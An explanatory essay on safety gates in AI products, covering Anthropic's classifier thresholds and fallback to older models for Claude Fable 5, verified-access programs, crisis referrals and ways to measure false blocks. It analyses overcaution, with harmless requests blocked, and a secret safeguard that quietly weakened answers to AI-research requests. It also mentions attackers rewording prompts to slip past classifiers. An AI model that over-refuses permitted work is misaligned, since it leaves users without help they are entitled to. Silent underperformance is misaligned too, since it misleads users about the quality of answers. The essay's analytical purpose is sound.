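Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company choosing a cautious threshold and then revising it. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, intended for a small group of trusted partners. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

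Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. In biology and chemistry, however, the company chose to send most requests to the older model.

This choice makes sense under the formula. If one harmful answer about a biological weapon would be a million times worse than one lost answer, the threshold is about one in a million, and few detailed biology questions can be shown to be that safe. Anthropic hasn't published such a ratio. It argues that its own tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that the result could be catastrophic. The fallback also made caution less disruptive, because a blocked user still received an answer.

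Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. One purpose of the margin is to allow for the classifier's errors, since a lower threshold will still catch a dangerous request that gets a fairly low score.

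A wide margin also protects against people who try to get around the gate, because many attempts get only slightly past it and reach material that is probably harmless. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats *p* as a fixed property of the conversation, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until its score falls. A team that expects attackers therefore has reason to set the threshold lower than the formula suggests.

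In July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in | Block until access can be limited to people known to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
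| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, though the margin will catch some requests |

Anthropic isn't very worried about the low-risk requests, so many blocks in that category are false suppressions even though they follow its policy.

Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier to be stricter at the end of June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The company said the technique had given access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. That risk alone would hardly justify interrupting more programmers. But the US government had placed export controls on the model after learning of the report, and Anthropic had taken it offline for everyone, so leaving the gap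 open would probably also have prolonged the suspension.

Biology filtering, by contrast, became less restrictive in August. After the retraining described earlier, Anthropic said users would see far fewer switches when asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, so the company doesn't consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development.

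### What the published reductions mean

Anthropic has published several figures on how its safeguards changed, but they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with most biology and chemistry blocked | Safeguards fire in under 5% of sessions |
| June 30 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
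| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related switches |
| Around September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with a narrower cybersecurity classifier | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the 85% and the 60% together in covering Fable 5.1. The 85% is the August improvement, measured against the launch of Fable 5, not a further cut. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to biology-related switches in general, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is correct, a working biologist could see little improvement.

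The 60% partly comes from a change in the rule. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them, so some requests that used to set off the gate no longer would, even without a better detector. The 60% is also measured against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the stricter classifier from the end of June, part of the gain only reverses the extra false alarms that the retraining caused.

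In the system card for Fable 5.1, which covers its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to be triggered than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic also reports that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 is more capable. A wider margin is compatible with fewer false positives if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Fable 5.2, which followed on November 9, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

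None of the announcements from June to September includes a miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get past the gate. Without one, a fall in false alarms is hard to interpret. In the example of a million conversations, replacing the broad gate with the narrow one cuts false suppressions by 95% but triples missed unsafe conversations. A company that published only the 95% would appear to have improved its gate without missing more unsafe conversations. Anthropic said the August classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests but gave no rate.

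The launch announcement contains some evidence about misses. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known methods for getting around safeguards. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress toward one in a short initial test. These results suggest that the gate is hard to defeat, but they don't show how much harmful material it misses in ordinary use, or whether the August and September changes increased or reduced that amount.

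The announcements also don't break down the 5% of sessions by subject, so readers can't calculate rates from the later reductions. If biology had caused switches in 2% of sessions, an 85% cut would leave 0.3%. If it had caused them in 0.5%, the same cut would leave less than 0.1%, and most users would never have noticed the change.

An average over all sessions also hides how much the block rate varies by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 5%, because a virologist could be blocked on almost every question even if users in other fields, such as novelists, may never be blocked. Such measurements also go out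 of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outsider's test of harmless academic questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

### The complaints, and the alternative of a later release

Critics said from the beginning that the gate was too broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* makes this complaint in its title, but calls the company's caution about hacking understandable. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the cybersecurity and biology filters "quite sensitive", based on examples users were posting online, and says they could be frustrating. It also says Anthropic is entitled to use them and is being consistent in doing so.

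Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If programmers leave after too many false alarms, the model's provider loses their future business as well as the blocked request. A team that counts only the value of the lost answer will therefore set *B* too low.

As of September, Anthropic also charged users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. A user whose harmless question is blocked this way gets no answer and still pays a small charge.

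At the launch, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first and said the company was working on improvements. Anthropic's main defense is that making the safeguards more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

This is a strong argument because the broad gate left blocked users not much worse off than a delay would have. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, a biologist would have spent the summer using Opus 4.8. With the broad gate, the biologist asked Fable 5 a question and got an answer from Opus 4.8, losing little more than some patience and perhaps a small charge. People with questions about other subjects got the better model right away. The timing also supports the company's estimate, since the narrower biology classifier arrived about eight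 weeks after the launch.

But the argument weakens over time. Once a company can build a more precise gate, it no longer needs a broad one to avoid delaying the product, and every false suppression is a real loss again. The argument also assumes that releasing the model with a much looser gate would have been too dangerous, which rests largely on Anthropic's own tests of what the model can do. Critics who accept that assumption have little reason to object to the June launch, but they can still reasonably ask how quickly the company narrows the gate and what evidence it publishes when it does.

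### Looser gates for verified users

According to Anthropic, the difference between a professional and an attacker who ask for the same help is who is doing the work and with what authorization. A better classifier can't determine this from the request, but a provider can check who the user is.

Verification lowers *p* in the formula but doesn't change the losses. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same detailed virology question, 5 of them mean harm, and *L* − *S* is 1,000 times *B*. The threshold is about 0.1% and *p* is 0.5%, so the gate should withhold the answer from all 1,000. Now suppose the provider verifies 900 of the harmless users, and only 1 in 100,000 people who pass such checks means harm. For these 900, *p* is 0.001%, which is below the threshold, so the product should answer. The answer is probably worth more to a working researcher than to the average user, which raises *B* and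 strengthens the case for answering.

Anthropic has two programs of this kind. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for biology research and development, and keeps all other safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after reviewing their safety controls and governance. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

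Access has widened slowly. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. In September, R&D World described the life sciences program as invitation-only. By November, security teams could apply for advanced capabilities on several models, and vetted organizations could get Mythos 5.2 through the two programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

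These arrangements favor people who belong to a recognized institution. A freelance security researcher may do the same work as an employee of a large bank but have nobody to vouch for it. OpenAI's program requires a service agreement with an institution, which excludes people who work alone. A small laboratory outside the United States could not get Mythos 5.1 at first, however careful it was. These users still face the strict filter, even if the provider has solved the problem for its largest customers.

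Verification can even make their position worse. In the virology example, the provider verifies 900 people, and 5 of the remaining 100 mean harm. The probability for an unverified user has risen from 0.5% to 5%, though nobody's intentions have changed. Similarly, if 1 person in 2,000 who asks a milder question means harm, *p* is 0.05% and everyone gets an answer. If nine-tenths of the harmless users then move to a verified program, *p* rises to about 0.5% for the rest, and under the formula the provider should now withhold the answer from them. A provider that resets its threshold after each wave of verification could block students and hobbyists more and more often.

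Loosening a gate for approved users also carries a risk. An approved user may turn out to be malicious, or an attacker may steal an honest user's account, and the looser gate will then let through requests that the ordinary one would have stopped. The provider can limit the damage by, for example, keeping the ordinary cybersecurity gate in place for a verified biologist.

When a provider can't verify its users, legitimate users can also lose access. The export controls of June 12 restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals only. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1.

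A less formal method is to use what the provider already knows about an account. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This method could help a student or freelancer who would never qualify for a formal program, because it requires no application or institutional affiliation. But a new user has no history for the provider to judge, and someone who doesn't know which signals count can do little to improve them.

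## Choosing what the user sees instead

When a gate withholds the usual output, the product has to show something in its place, even if only an empty space. A good replacement lowers *S*, the harm that silence does in an unsafe conversation, but a poor one can do more harm than the original output would have. The best choice depends mostly on whether the user asked for the missing output and why the gate fired.

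### Showing nothing

When nobody requested the output, as with suggested replies to an email about a death, showing nothing is better than showing a notice. A notice such as "We have hidden suggestions because this message mentions a death" draws attention to the software when it should be unobtrusive, and if the filter has misclassified the message, the notice is also wrong about something painful. The company can explain its general rule on a help page instead.

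People using a chat assistant usually retry when they get a blank response. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that retrying won't work, because the blocked text is still in the history. A user who gets no explanation could try several times before giving up.

### A fixed message or a change of subject

A fixed message takes little effort to produce, and a lawyer or clinician can approve every word in advance. A change of subject keeps the conversation moving. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried both at Facebook with BlenderBot, a chatbot far weaker than today's assistants.

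One fallback was a fixed message that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other asked whether the user would like to discuss something else and proposed a topic chosen at random from a list of 1,087. To compare them, the researchers trained two versions of BlenderBot, each to produce one of the fallbacks without a separate classifier. Crowdworkers then read pairs of conversations, one with a modified bot and one with the original, and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

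The version with the fixed message won 40% of its comparisons with the original bot, significantly less than half. The version that changed the subject won 46%, a shortfall that could be chance. Xu and colleagues concluded that changing the subject is more engaging, though they never compared the two versions directly. On a set of Reddit threads, a toxicity classifier flagged 10.0% of the original bot's replies, 1.8% of the fixed-message version's and 0.9% of the subject-changing version's. But the subject-changing version used its fallback more often, in 66.1% of replies compared with 50.4% for the fixed-message version.

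The researchers then built a "two-stage" chatbot, which combines a gate with a response filter by using a separate classifier to check both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either one, the bot changes the subject. To measure safety, three people judged each bot's replies in 180 conversations where someone had tried to provoke a chatbot.

| Chatbot | Safe replies under provocation | Comparisons won against the original | Replies that changed the subject in ordinary chat |
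|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With a sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With a general safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier trained on provocative chats | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| With the provocation and topic classifiers together | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the 37% differs significantly from an even split. The topic classifier steered away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, and it interrupted ordinary chats about three times as often as the general safety classifier. But how often people see a fallback doesn't seem to fully determine whether they tolerate it, because a bot that combined the two classifiers also changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies and still won half its comparisons. Xu and colleagues could not explain this result.

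A change of subject works best on someone who is trying to provoke the bot. When one user boasted about taking people's belongings in a park, the two-stage bot proposed talking about Cheetos. The same reply to someone whose mother has just died would be cruel. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to people who talk about harming themselves, so their results don't support changing the subject in those conversations.

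A fixed message is safer in such cases, but it soon irritates users because it stays the same however they rephrase the question. It suits a narrow service whose users have an obvious other place to get help, such as a bank's help desk that can include a phone number in the message.

### Handing the conversation to a weaker model

If the danger comes from what a model can do, a less capable model can often answer instead. Anthropic uses this fallback for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, the user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

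The switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the model back. This prevents the old text from triggering the gate at every new message, but it also sends later harmless questions to the weaker model. A student who asks about a toxin in her third message and then sends 27 more messages about her essay would get 28 answers from Opus.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable 5 again or send it to a less capable model. Someone checking a difficult proof may prefer a pause to a weaker answer. A pause could be worse than a switch for a job that runs overnight, because nobody is there to respond.

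The fallback model, Opus, has its own safety systems, which may block the same request. Anthropic blocks some requests without trying a second model, including attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Users can still ask those models to explain an answer.

#### What developers have to do

The visible notice is a feature of Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on Claude through the API has to request the fallback, and the June 2026 instructions required it to do so on every call. Bricken and colleagues point out that features such as a "try again" button often build their own requests and can easily omit the setting. The product's users then get a refusal instead of an answer from Opus.

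A developer can also hide the switch by accident. A response normally contains a marker where one model took over from another. But once a message has moved the conversation to Opus, later requests go straight there and their responses contain no marker, though the usage record still shows which model answered. An app that checks only for the marker would tell users about the first switched answer and leave them to assume that Fable 5 wrote the rest.

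#### Who pays

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input of any request it blocked before the model produced output. It has since started charging for some categories.

| Event | Charge as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity block before any output | None |
| Biology, distillation or AI-development block before any output | The blocked request |
| Block partway through an answer | The input and the text produced so far, at the blocked model's rates |
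| Opus answers after a switch | The Opus answer as well, at Opus rates, with a credit |

The credit exists because a new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Providers normally store a model's processing of earlier messages in a cache and charge much less to reuse it, but a different model can't use that cache. Under the June terms, Anthropic charged 10% of the ordinary input price for the text that Opus had to read again, instead of the usual 1.25 or 2 times that price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the user paid the price of 10,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 125,000 or 200,000.

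The credit doesn't cover the charge for the blocked request itself. Anthropic could keep that charge to discourage attackers, but refund it to users who successfully report a mistake.

### Hidden suppression and the reversal of June 2026

Anthropic originally handled cutting-edge AI development differently. When Fable 5 detected a related request, such as one about building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* describes three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, using steering vectors to alter the model's internal calculations as it writes, and adjusting the model's parameters.

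Anthropic disclosed the practice on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch on June 9. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics of the practice included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage".

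Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

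Many of the critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, and the reversal left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that a lab with the top-ranked model should stop using it for its own frontier AI work and give everyone else access. The category still exists in Fable 5.1, with a visible switch.

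#### The case for secrecy

A notice helps people get around a gate because they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. If the gate weakens answers silently, they can't easily tell whether a poor answer comes from the gate or from the model's real limits. The company can then draw a narrow boundary that takes people longer to locate exactly.

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* quotes another part of the company's statement, where Anthropic warns that visible safeguards are easier to work around than invisible ones and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

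#### The case for notice

An honest user can't detect a hidden safeguard either. A researcher who sees a notice can reword the question, report a mistake or use another company's model, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build an experiment on it. Wrongly suppressing an answer therefore does more harm when the product hides it, and a lower error rate may not make up for the extra harm.

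Suppose a hidden safeguard weakens the answers to 2 harmless requests in every 100,000, and each weakened answer wastes 10 hours of someone's work. The total loss is 20 hours. A visible safeguard with a less precise boundary might interrupt 20 harmless requests, ten times as many, but delay each user by only 15 minutes, for a total of 5 hours.

Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claim of very few false positives hard to check, because people can't report interference they never noticed. Once the system card disclosed the practice, anyone doing machine-learning research had reason to distrust every disappointing answer from Fable 5, including the great majority that Anthropic had not interfered with.

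The argument for telling users that output was withheld is stronger when they asked for that output. A company can tell them without revealing the details of its detection rule. There is less reason to give notice of a missing ad or reply suggestion, because an empty space doesn't mislead anyone about the quality of what they received.

### Ending the conversation

Closing a chat is the most drastic fallback, and Anthropic reserves it for extreme cases. In August 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The model itself decides when to do this, so the feature resembles a refusal more than a gate. Anthropic introduced it mainly in case the models have welfare that abusive conversations could harm, though the company is highly uncertain whether they do.

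Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't add messages to it but can start a new chat immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which preserves the useful parts of a long conversation.

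These options make ending a conversation by mistake less harmful, but they also make the feature a weak barrier against misuse, since a determined person can start again at once. A product that needs to stop repeated abuse would have to act on the user's account.

The exception for people at risk is well founded. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a review of earlier studies, reports cases in which chatbots abruptly ended conversations about suicidal thoughts without explanation, leaving users feeling abandoned or disoriented. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites research in which safety measures harmed users by stopping therapeutic conversations at critical moments. But the most common concern in that review, raised in 21 of the studies, was inadequate crisis detection,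 so removing the safety measures would make a more widely reported problem worse.

### When the user is in distress

#### How people take a blocked reply

For *It happened to be the perfect thing* (2024), Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and advice to see a professional, had disrupted conversations they valued. An 18-year-old in the United Kingdom described being rejected after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Another participant began to censor himself after the chatbot flagged a message for no reason he could see. The chatbot kept telling a third to speak to a professional, though she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped.

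A therapy chatbot that stops responding when self-injury comes up fails the people it was built to help. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, one young person who self-injures said "sometimes I need to talk about it", but the several therapy chatbots they had tried would not continue when the subject came up.

These studies are small, and most participants had chosen to rely on chatbots. They show that a blocked reply can hurt, but not how often it does or whether an unrestricted reply would have been better. Participants in the interviews by Siddals and colleagues also wanted better safety measures, so their complaints aren't a request to remove them.

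The wording of the block is only part of the user's experience. *Beyond the Single Turn (2026)*, which drew on a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals, divides a refusal into phases: what the user expected, the refusal itself, its wording, any referral, and what happens afterwards. Designers who test only the wording will not learn which users close the app without contacting anyone.

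#### Referral to human help

A referral gives the user a crisis line, a clinician or another person to contact. It is the obvious fallback when someone mentions suicide, and some laws require it. California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service. A companion chatbot in either state can't respond with only an empty space or a change of subject.

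Many people don't follow a referral. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. About 70% score high for severity, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people in the United States who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and 52.8% had never tried a helpline. Some had turned to a chatbot because they were in conflict with the person they would normally confide in.

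Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do after a user declines referrals. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from 8 companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined each referral, up to ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, and 99.7% of the time it did so in its first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first, with an average of 0.01. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

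How persistently a chatbot recommends help is a poor measure of care by itself. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make contacting another person seem less necessary.

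Only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help included a question about why the user was refusing. Training for people who might meet someone in a suicidal crisis teaches them to ask this. Someone who is afraid that a helpline will call the police needs a different answer from someone who can't speak aloud because their family is in the next room.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and their scripted user repeated the same refusals. The study recorded only what the models wrote and involved no real users, so it can't determine how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. It does show that a product needs a plan for the second message, and a gate that shows the same crisis number every time it fires doesn't have one.

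#### Sending the conversation to a more careful model

A weaker model makes little sense as a fallback for a person in distress, and OpenAI took the opposite approach. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), it said it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

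By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system on a wider range of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. ChatGPT switched models for one message at a time, so it did not leave the user with another model for the rest of the chat. But it identified the active model only when the user asked, and The Decoder reported that most switches would therefore have gone unnoticed.

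OpenAI had a better reason for discretion than Anthropic had with AI researchers. It was trying to improve the answer, and a notice about a safety model might feel like another rejection. But people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, reacted strongly when its answers changed. A small label naming the model would have told them what had happened without describing them as distressed.

OpenAI then improved the default model, which reduced the need for a switch. In October 2025 it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. It later removed the router for people on its free and $5 plans and sent all their requests to GPT-5.2 Instant. The Decoder noted that this also ended the rerouting of distressed users. OpenAI justified the change by saying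 that the new model scored as well as or better than its reasoning models on most safety tests, including those for mental health.

If the default model is as good, answering directly is simpler than rerouting, and the product no longer has to detect distress before it can respond well. The risk is that the company has removed a second safeguard based on its own tests. OpenAI has continued to work on the main model, and in May 2026 it reported that training ChatGPT to recognize warning signs across a long conversation had improved safe responses by 50% in difficult cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without its notes on earlier risks.

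A referral can also go to someone the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This could reach a user who would never call a helpline, but a false alarm would reveal something about a private conversation. The threshold for notifying the contact should therefore be much higher than for giving a more careful answer, and a human check before the message goes out is worth the delay.

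### What a notice should include

When a product withholds an answer someone asked for, its notice should cover four points. The examples below are for an invented chat assistant that has blocked a question about viruses and passed it to a weaker model.

| The notice should explain | Example | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| What the product withheld | "Our main model didn't answer this. A less capable model wrote the reply below." | Presenting the weaker answer as the usual one |
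| Why, in general terms | "Our safety check found material related to restricted biology, possibly in an earlier message or a file." | Accusing the user, or quoting the exact phrase that triggered the gate |
| What the user can do | "You can edit your message and try again, continue with this model, or apply for verified access." | Offering only a "retry" button that will trigger the same block |
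| How to report an error | "If this was a mistake, tell us here." | Sending the user to a general help page |

The reporting link should appear beside the blocked answer, where the user has the details at hand. Anthropic already does something similar. Users can press thumbs-down on a switched answer in its chat app or type a feedback command in Claude Code, and developers can submit an appeal form.

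A notice to someone who may be suicidal needs different wording. It should leave out words such as "flagged" and "restricted", which sound like an accusation, and the reporting link can appear later. The assistant might write: "I can't help with that part, but I'm concerned about you. Are you safe right now? You can call or text 988 to reach a crisis counselor. If something makes that difficult, tell me what it is." Because 988 is a US number, the product would have to change it for users elsewhere. Clinicians should test the wording with people who have been suicidal. If the user answers "I don't want to talk to anyone else", the gate should not trigger again and repeat the notice.

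## Testing the system and finding who is wrongly cut off

False suppressions are harder to notice than misses, because users can't complain about a suggestion they never saw and the logs contain no output for a reviewer to judge. Ordinary product statistics don't show the problem either. The tap rate, for example, is based only on suggestions people saw, so it can stay the same while the gate withholds suggestions in thousands of harmless conversations.

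This imbalance tends to make a gate stricter over time. A team that hears only about misses will lower the threshold after each complaint, and the extra false suppressions won't produce complaints that lead the team to raise it again. Retraining can make this worse. If the next version is trained on how users responded to the output they saw, the data will exclude the withheld output and so contain no evidence that the classifier was wrong to withhold it.

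### Running the gate without acting on it

The most informative test is to run the gate in shadow mode, where it records whether it would have withheld the output in real conversations but doesn't affect what the product shows. Reviewers then label a sample of conversations by deciding whether it is better to show the product's output or nothing.

A team can continue testing after launch by generating the withheld output in the background without showing it to users. This takes some extra computing. Strangers also read conversations about illness and death as part of the testing, so the company needs users' permission and should remove names first.

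How many conversations do the reviewers need? Suppose the team believes that its gate wrongly fires in 0.1% of harmless conversations and wants to know that rate to within half its value, or 0.05 percentage points either way. For a rate *p*, a margin *d* and 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.0005, *n* is about 15,400 harmless conversations. The sample has to be this large because the precision depends on the number of false alarms found, and 15,400 conversations would contain only about 15. The formula still slightly understates the uncertainty, since 15 false alarms are compatible with a true rate from about 0.055% to 0.16%. A team that labels 1,000 harmless conversations and finds no false alarms can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

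False suppression is hard to notice, but the company can measure it with far fewer labels by sampling only the conversations in which the gate fired. For example, the narrow gate from the discussion of thresholds fired 5,245 times in a million conversations and was wrong 995 times. The company can read the number of firings from its logs, so it needs to estimate only the share that were wrong, which is about 19%. Estimating that share to within half its value takes about 66 labels. Multiplying it by the number of firings and dividing by the number of harmless conversations, which is close to a million, gives the false-positive rate. This method works only if the company keeps the withheld output for review.

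Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. The same gate missed 750 unsafe conversations among the 994,755 in which it didn't fire, or 0.075%. Estimating that rate to within half its value takes about 20,400 labels from a random sample. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where most misses probably are, reduces the number of labels needed, as long as the team weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers must also be very accurate. If they mistakenly called 1 in 200 harmless conversations unsafe, the apparent miss rate would be more than six times the true rate, so a second reviewer should check every apparent miss.

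Using a language model as the reviewer would save money, but the team has to check its judgment first. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models which of two chatbot answers showed more moderation, with four possible verdicts. On pairs of ChatGPT answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the people 14% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

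### Releasing a few withheld outputs

Reviewers can only guess how a user would have reacted. A product team can find out by releasing a small random share of the output the system would otherwise withhold.

This is best done in conversations that scored just above the threshold. Under the cost formula, showing output and withholding it have the same expected cost at the threshold, so releasing output just above it adds little expected cost. Suppose an email product withholds suggestions in 50,000 conversations a day, and 10,000 of them scored only slightly above the threshold. Releasing 1% of those 10,000 shows users 100 extra suggestions a day. If people tap them about as often as ordinary suggestions, the gate is probably too strict in that range.

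The choice has to be random within the range, or the released cases won't represent the rest. Taps are also incomplete evidence because, as Robertson and colleagues pointed out, a suggestion can offend someone who never taps it. A small "not appropriate" button beside the released suggestions would capture some of these cases.

Some gates should never release withheld output at random. No company should test its biological weapons filter by letting a few blocked answers through, or send cheerful suggestions to people who may be suicidal. If a company has promised to keep ads out of conversations about personal health, showing even one would break the promise. It can only test that gate by generating the ad without showing it to the user and having people review it.

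### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two conversations that are identical except for one fact. If the fact matters, the gate's decision should change. For example, a gate on reply suggestions should fire on "My father died on Sunday, can you cover my shift?" but not on "My father arrives on Sunday, can you cover my shift?" If the fact doesn't matter, the decision should stay the same, so a gate on ads should treat "My husband and I need a hotel in Leeds" the same way whether the sender is called Sarah or David.

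Paired requests can reveal unequal treatment with few examples. Suppose a team runs 200 hotel requests in both versions, and the gate fires only on the David version in 12 pairs and only on the Sarah version in 2. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The team also doesn't need to know any real user's sexual orientation.

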